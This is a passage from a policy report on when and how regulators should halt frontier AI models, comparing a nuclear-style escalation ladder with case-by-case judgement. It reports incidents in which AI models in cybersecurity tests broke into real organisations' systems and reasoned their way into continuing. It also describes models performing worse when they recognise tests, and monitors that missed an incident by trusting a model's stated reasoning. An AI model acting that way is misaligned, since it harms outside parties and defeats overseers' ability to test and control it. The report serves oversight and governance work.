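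Those conditions worked much like the NRC's restart checklist. The Garante wrote them after the halt, when it knew what was wrong, and let OpenAI finish the slower work after restarting. The order shows that a regulator can stop an AI service quickly and end the halt in an orderly way. It is weaker evidence about halts over dangerous capabilities, because the Garante could compare OpenAI's conduct with existing legal duties instead of judging what the model might do.

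### American laws and pledges

In the United States, the main laws and pledges written for advanced AI rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

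New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. Neither law now gives officials an express power to halt a model because it is dangerous.

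The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, contains no such power either. It is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed:

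- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors' work. An auditor could still make a halt more likely by finding a problem that the company had missed or played down. But the company, its board or a government with some other legal power would have to decide how to respond.

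Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. *Reason* reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. It is the only one of these American measures that would legally require a stop, and a model's capabilities could trigger that stop before the model had caused any harm.

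### The 18-day halt of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government halted two AI models in June 2026 under an export law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, a Commerce Department letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

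#### The legal basis

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explained that such letters let the government skip the usual public notice and comment. The government had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

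The export rules were a poor fit for this purpose. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreign nationals and identified no military-intelligence use. Someone who sends a question to a model never receives its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The Commerce Department had itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology did not count as releasing it. The government could answer that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its replies.

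S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the main statute that people use to challenge federal agencies in court. The company Legion Legaltech sued anyway on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

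#### The disputed evidence

The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that researchers at Amazon had found. It led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and had used export controls only after the company refused.

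Anthropic disputed how serious the security concern was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. An NRC shutdown order, by contrast, has to state the facts behind it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

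Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, and other researchers who have the Amazon report could repeat the test. The government has published nothing comparable. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the jailbreak was a weak reason to halt Fable while leaving rival models alone. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar cyber abilities. The Pentagon had also been in a legal fight with Anthropic since earlier in the year. The dispute does not prove that the order was retaliation, but without a published standard, the government could not easily show that it would have treated another company the same way.

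The government had a stronger case that a fix was needed. Within three weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

#### How it ended

On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos for some US organisations. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, which it had imposed 18 days earlier. Besides the new classifier, Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the controls ended after the company agreed to security commitments.

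Some of those promises covered much more than the jailbreak. Anthropic said they partly reflected work it was already doing. The government had published no conditions for lifting the order, so outsiders cannot tell which promises it insisted on.

Anthropic wrote that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a way to score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. This could give jailbreaks something like the NRC's colours. But the June proposal had no cut-off scores, and its only firm response was for Anthropic to start deploying preliminary safeguards immediately in the most severe cases. It left open what score would justify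 a government halt.

### What the companies have promised

The developers' frameworks are more like an escalation ladder, because each describes dangerous capabilities in advance and links at least some of them to a response. The table summarises one dated version of each framework.

| Framework | Thresholds | Promised response | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified what they should be | Company leaders decide, with advice from an internal safety group. The board can reverse them |
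| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | A review of the case that the risk is acceptable before release, and before large-scale internal use for some AI research capabilities | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Capabilities such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons and automating AI research | Regular public reports on risk, with a delay in development only in limited circumstances | Anthropic's leaders, with board approval for changes to the policy |

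OpenAI's framework contains the clearest trigger for stopping development. A model can reach the Critical level in self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The trigger is measurable in principle, though people could argue about what counts as a generation. It would come late, since a model that met it would already have been speeding up AI research for months.

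OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the decision, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to relax its requirements quietly, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

Anthropic has weakened its commitment to pause. Its original 2023 policy required it to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safety measures in place in time. The February 2026 version dropped that general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay development mainly when it has a significant lead over competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. The company argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers might set the pace of development.

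The change matters because the old promise was meant to apply when stopping would set the company back. A company with a large lead can pause and stay ahead, but one in a close race has the strongest reason to decide its safeguards are good enough. Under the new policy, Anthropic can still pause in a close race but has not committed to doing so.

None of the three frameworks gives users, or people a model might harm, a right to appeal a company's decision not to halt. Unlike a nuclear plant under an NRC shutdown order, none of the companies needs an outside regulator's approval to resume. A company that halted would normally resume once its own leaders were satisfied with the safeguards.

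California's SB 53 makes these promises somewhat harder to break. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty, though it can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore discourages companies from quietly ignoring a pause commitment, but it also gives them a reason not to make a firm one.

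## Choosing between a pre-specified ladder and discretion for AI halts

The NRC combines written rules with discretion, whereas the governments that halted ChatGPT and Fable acted on their own judgement. The lower steps of the NRC's ladder follow fixed rules, but placing a plant in Column 5 is a judgement, and the agency's emergency power to shut a plant is separate from the ladder. The NRC can also rewrite the thresholds, as it did for Columns 2, 3 and 4 in *Change Notice 26-022* (2026).

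Anyone designing a system for AI halts therefore has to choose which decisions to make in advance. A regulator could specify the trigger and leave the response open, or specify a set of responses and let officials decide when to use each one.

### What the theory and the nuclear comparison support

The best-known theory of escalating regulation supports having several steps more than it supports fixed triggers. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite summarises the theory, which he developed with Ian Ayres and others. A regulator arranges its responses in a pyramid, with persuasion and other cheap measures at the bottom and the harshest at the top. It normally tries the lower ones first but makes clear that it can escalate, which gives companies a reason to cooperate early. If a regulator could only close a business, it would rarely dare to do so over a small failing, and companies would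 know that.

However, Braithwaite considers flexible listening more fundamental than the pyramid. Officials are supposed to escalate in response to how a company behaves, whereas under the Action Matrix most of those decisions follow from a count of colours. The pyramid's popularity is also only weak evidence that ladders work. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, observed that the pyramid had attracted most of the attention even though gradual escalation had proved difficult in practice.

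AI companies' safety frameworks rely on "if-then commitments", which have a fixed trigger but often only one or two steps. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds stronger security, controls on use and real-time monitoring.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many dealt with weapons, arms races or international bodies. A newer group looked at domestic safety regulation, including the NRC, and was fairly optimistic that AI regulators could adapt its methods. Critics often object that nuclear technology is too different from AI to offer many lessons. They usually argue that AI is software and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development,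 that it changes quickly, and that people disagree about its dangers.

Detection is a serious problem for a treaty between rival states, but less so for a national regulator that can require a known company to open its records. The speed of AI development matters more for a ladder because it makes triggers obsolete, and disagreement about the dangers makes triggers hard to set in the first place. Hatz argued that regulators can learn from such differences which nuclear methods would fail if copied directly.

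### Predictability

If a company knows what will trigger a halt, it can try to avoid one, and outsiders can tell whether the regulator acted when it should have. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed when that advantage is worth the effort. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act. A standard, such as "reasonable assurance", gets much of its content afterwards, when an official or a court applies it. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. On cost alone, a rule is therefore the better choice when:

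number of cases > extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per case

Suppose a precise trigger takes 3,000 more staff hours to write than a general test, and saves 100 hours each time officials use it. It recovers the extra hours after 30 cases. An AI regulator might see 30 failed safeguards in a few months, but hopefully never 30 catastrophes. This favours rules for common, minor failures and judgement for rare ones, which is roughly how the NRC divides its columns. However, the calculation leaves out the harm from delay. When hours matter, a trigger may be worth writing even if officials use it only once.

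Discretion is also less predictable for companies. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which compared principles with rules for regulating advanced AI, noted that principles leave companies to work out how to comply and give regulators significant discretion to disagree later.

But a list of triggers covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tried them on ten incidents. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. Harm that builds up slowly was harder to assess. In one case, OpenAI had estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation was severe enough to count, and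 the incident had no clear beginning. It met the criteria only because they included a rule for grouping incidents with a common cause.

One remedy is to make an unusual change the trigger. Banks expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers could do the same with signs of distress among users, once they had agreed on what to count. But this works only if somebody has thought to measure the problem. For a danger that nobody anticipated, a regulator needs an emergency power in addition to the ladder, as the NRC did for Peach Bottom's sleeping operators. This is a good argument for adding discretion, but it does little to weaken the case for fixed triggers on familiar failures.

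### Equal treatment

Fixed triggers should also ensure that two companies with the same problem get the same response. Equal treatment is hard to demonstrate without a published standard, as the Fable dispute showed.

But AI has no accepted counterpart to core damage frequency, which the NRC uses to compare a faulty pump at one plant with a fire hazard at another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that most AI risk standards predate today's general-purpose models and that the field still lacks a stable scientific consensus.

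Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, came closest to a common measure. For each way of misusing a model, they proposed to estimate the harm in a year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the difference between the totals with and without AI. This difference is then adjusted for how widely the developer releases the model, so a model anyone can download may count for more than the same model offered through a controlled service.

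Anterola and colleagues' results differed greatly by subject. For cybercrime, they started from an existing estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI added 1 per cent to that, the extra harm could be from $1 billion to $10 billion. This tenfold range is as wide as the NRC's White band, and it comes from just one of the inputs. They chose many of the other values themselves, for illustration.

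They could not set a threshold for biological weapons because sophisticated attacks are too rare for anyone to check an estimate against experience, and no current test covers the whole process in a way that different companies accept.

The proposed threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is based on progress instead of harm. A model crosses it if AI progress is at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. The leading companies might all accept this threshold because it comes from the least demanding of their own. But by the time a regulator could confirm that a model had crossed it, AI would have made at least 15 months of normal progress in three months.

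The NRC's own practice is a good reply to the objection, because the agency grades failings in areas such as security without a risk model. An AI regulator could similarly use agreed categories while researchers improve the numbers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes adapting the method behind core damage frequency, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that other industries calculate acceptable risk in various ways. In the meantime, a regulator can set thresholds for a model's capabilities, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains are easier to evaluate than its risk.

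Even with better measurement, someone must still decide how much risk to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, close to the risks of everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should supply the numbers and let others decide. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have taken over that decision. If a government applied the companies' thresholds to everyone, it would treat the companies equally, but the public would still not have agreed to the risk.

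For now, a ladder can ensure that the same event gets the same response at every company, though a cyber problem and a biological problem at the same level may not be equally dangerous.

### Early and cheap correction

An inspection costs far less than a shutdown, so officials can order one on weaker evidence and catch a problem while it is small. But the NRC's timetable would be much too slow for this in AI. The agency reviews plants every quarter and allows 255 days to settle a finding's colour. If a regulator working at that pace had found a problem in Claude Opus 4.5 when Anthropic released it in November 2025, it might not have graded the problem until the following July or August. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

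A quarterly schedule suits machines that change slowly, but a ladder can move faster. Even the NRC can move a plant between reviews, and a reactor's automatic trip takes seconds. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes between circuit breakers and escalation. Circuit breakers are automatic measures that responders prepare beforehand and can reset quickly, and they suit accidents that end once someone breaks a connection. In escalation, responders keep each step in place until they are confident the problem is contained. The paper recommends escalation when an AI system is actively working against the responders.

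An AI regulator would need automatic stops for events in which a delay of hours matters, and inspections for weaknesses that develop over months. It would sometimes have to act before any harm occurred. Gomez and colleagues would allow this when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm. They criticise California's SB 53 for treating the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it causes injury or damage.

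Faster triggers will also produce more false alarms. Automatic stops should therefore be short, narrow and easy to reverse.

### Resistance to pressure

Officials are under the most pressure to delay a halt when it would be expensive, as the NRC's negotiations over Davis-Besse showed. A trigger that the regulator wrote before anyone knew which company it would affect makes halting the default, so the company has to argue for an exception rather than officials having to build a case for stopping. Voluntary commitments offer much less protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on their policies for pausing development if safeguards proved inadequate. The best four scored 50 per cent, and the other eight scored 25 per cent or less.

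But a fixed trigger gives companies a reason to optimise for the measurement. Anthropic tested how much its models improved people's scores on risky biology tasks, with a twofold improvement as a warning threshold. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82, and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97. The company judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues warned that these were small trials without confidence intervals, so the differences could be due to chance. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may perform worse as a result.

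None of this suggests that Anthropic aimed for 1.97. But a company whose release depended on such a result could lower it by a few hundredths in many innocent-looking ways, such as by changing who takes part or how much time they get.

A regulator can make thresholds harder to game by having outsiders run tests that the developer has not seen. It could also treat a threshold as crossed unless the developer shows that the result is below it by more than the margin of error. Real incidents are useful evidence too, because a developer cannot tune its model to them in advance. Discretion does not prevent gaming, since an official who decides case by case has to rely on the same tests and is easier to lobby.

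Companies that cannot influence the measurement may try to get the threshold changed. The NRC's recent changes show how much difference changing a threshold can make. But a regulator still has to be able to revise its rules, especially for a technology that changes as fast as AI. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) draws on work by Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, who want regulators to keep assessing whether their methods work and to modify them accordingly.

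The best protection is probably to require the regulator to give notice of any change and publish its reasons, and to bar it from applying a new threshold to an open case. Braithwaite argues that money will corrupt regulation unless third parties take part. An AI regulator could let outside groups challenge a grade as too lenient, which the NRC's appeal procedure does not allow.

### An illustrative ladder for an AI developer

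The following ladder is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses three grades. In a *minor failure*, one safeguard fails but another prevents harm. In a *major failure*, no working safeguard remains, but no harm follows. In a *serious event*, a model causes significant harm or enters an outside system without permission.

| Level | Trigger | Response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine | Nothing worse than isolated minor failures | The developer fixes and records them, and inspectors check a sample | Not applicable |
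| 2. Explanation | Three minor failures with the same cause in 12 months, or one major failure | The developer reports the cause within 14 days, and inspectors test the fix | The fix passes tests that the developer has not seen |
| 3. Restriction | Two major failures open at once, or a missed Level 2 deadline | Outside testers examine related safeguards. The developer may not give the affected model more users or new tools | The testers find no further major failure |
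| 4. Partial stop | One serious event | The developer stops the activity involved within 24 hours. The regulator decides within 14 days what may resume | The developer meets published restart conditions |
| 5. Full stop | No fixed trigger: the regulator lacks reasonable assurance that the developer can or will control its models | The regulator orders the developer to stop releasing, running or training named models | The regulator approves a restart and publishes its reasons |

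The regulator can also order an emergency stop from any level. It must publish its reasons within a week, and the order lapses after 30 days unless a senior official renews it.

The fixed triggers cover the failures that a regulator would see most often. Level 4 combines a fixed trigger with judgement, since the stop is automatic but its scope is decided afterwards. The trigger depends on what happened, not why, because the cause may take months to establish. Level 5, like Column 5, is left to judgement.

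### Several minor failures in a year

Suppose users get past a developer's safety filter five times between January and November. A second filter blocks the dangerous answer each time. Three of the failures, in February, June and September, happen because the first filter doesn't check uploaded files. The other two have unrelated causes.

The September failure moves the developer to Level 2, where it has 14 days to explain why its earlier repairs did not work. Inspectors then test the new repair. The product stays available throughout. Similarly, EU rules already require financial firms to group computer incidents that share a root cause.

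An official working case by case might never act. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that even a good governance system can only reduce risk, so regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. Each of these five failures would look isolated if a different official handled it. But a more alert official could do better than the ladder by noticing the common cause in June, or by deciding that even five unrelated mistakes would suggest a careless company.

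The NRC's 2023 review of safety culture found that many small failings at a nuclear plant were a real warning sign, though most of the alarms would have been false. If the same pattern held for AI developers, that rate of false alarms would be acceptable for triggering a two-week analysis but not for triggering a halt.

Counting failures can also be unfair. A developer with a billion users will record more failures than one with a thousand, even if its safeguards are better. Requiring a common cause only partly solves this problem. A developer that looks hard for failures will also find more of them. International aviation rules address a similar problem by requiring near misses to be investigated without assigning blame. The AI regulator could count minor failures that a developer reports itself, but promise not to fine the developer for them.

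### One serious incident

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 are a good test of the ladder's upper levels. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It found signs of internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, and it disclosed them on 30 July.

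In each case, Anthropic had told a model that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left a connection open, and the model broke into a real organisation's systems while trying to complete its exercise. In August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matched what their developers intended). In September it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the most worrying incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

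Under the illustrative ladder, entering an outside system without permission is a serious event whatever the model believed, so a developer with a similar incident would go straight to Level 4 and have to stop that kind of test within 24 hours. Anthropic did this voluntarily, so the ladder would not have made it stop any sooner once it knew about the problem.

The larger difference is in the restart. An official who decided the case in early August, using Anthropic's first explanation, could reasonably have let the tests resume once the company had closed the connection. By September that would have looked too lenient. A separate incident had already given reason for caution on 4 August, when the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*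 (2026), the model had deliberately been given internet access in that case, so there was no faulty connection to close. A restart condition requiring an investigation of the model's behaviour, whatever the first explanation, would have covered both cases.

Case-by-case judgement is better for deciding how much to stop. Anthropic tested the models without the safeguards on its released products, and it found that Claude Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. This is a good reason not to take a public service offline. But when Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, two newer models still behaved harmfully about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5 in one such test. Counting incidents cannot establish whether a 30 per cent rate in a simulation is acceptable.

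A partial stop could increase the danger, because developers run these tests to learn what a model can do before they release it. If the regulator suspended the tests but let the developer release its next model on schedule, the public would get a model that nobody had properly tested. To prevent this, the regulator would also have to hold back any release that depended on the suspended tests.

### Inspectors, access and restart conditions

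The two approaches need different resources.

| | Ladder | Case-by-case judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | A standing team that grades failures consistently | A small senior team that can take on a case at short notice |
| Access | Regular reports in a standard form, and records to check them against | A legal power to demand any record, test result or model |
| Restart conditions | A minimum list written beforehand, with additions for the case | A list written for each case |

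Neither approach works if nobody notices the incident. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the break-ins itself. Anthropic's first search also missed the incident from January. The company later scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan's first stage. At one minute per record, that review would take one person about 77 working years.

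Inspectors would therefore need AI tools of their own, but could not rely on them completely. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the incidents, the monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they relied on the model's reasoning and treated its surroundings as simulated. Inspectors should also read a random sample themselves and check what the model did as well as the reasons it gave.

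The NRC's resident inspectors are a useful precedent because they are based permanently at plants and see ordinary work as well as the incidents a company reports. Some of the proposals Hatz reviewed would have private auditors check a developer's security and governance, and leave the most safety-critical tests to a public body. This would let the government's few experts concentrate on the most important judgements.

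Investigators also need access that does not depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that gives it wide access to records and lets employees share confidential information. The investigation initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. A regulator should have the legal power to extend an investigation without the company's consent.

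For an incident like Anthropic's, the minimum restart conditions could be:

- The developer has closed the route that the model used and checked its other test environments for similar faults.
- An outside investigator has examined the model's behaviour as well as the technical set-up.
- The developer's tests before release now cover that behaviour. Anthropic said that its earlier tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe.
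- Live monitoring can block the behaviour if it happens again.

Officials could add conditions, or defer existing ones if they published their reasons, much as an NRC restart panel can. Their approval should name the model, its safeguards and the tools it can use, because an AI developer may have replaced the model by the time the investigation ends, whereas a reactor that restarts is largely the same machine that stopped. The developer should have to apply again if it significantly changes any of the three.
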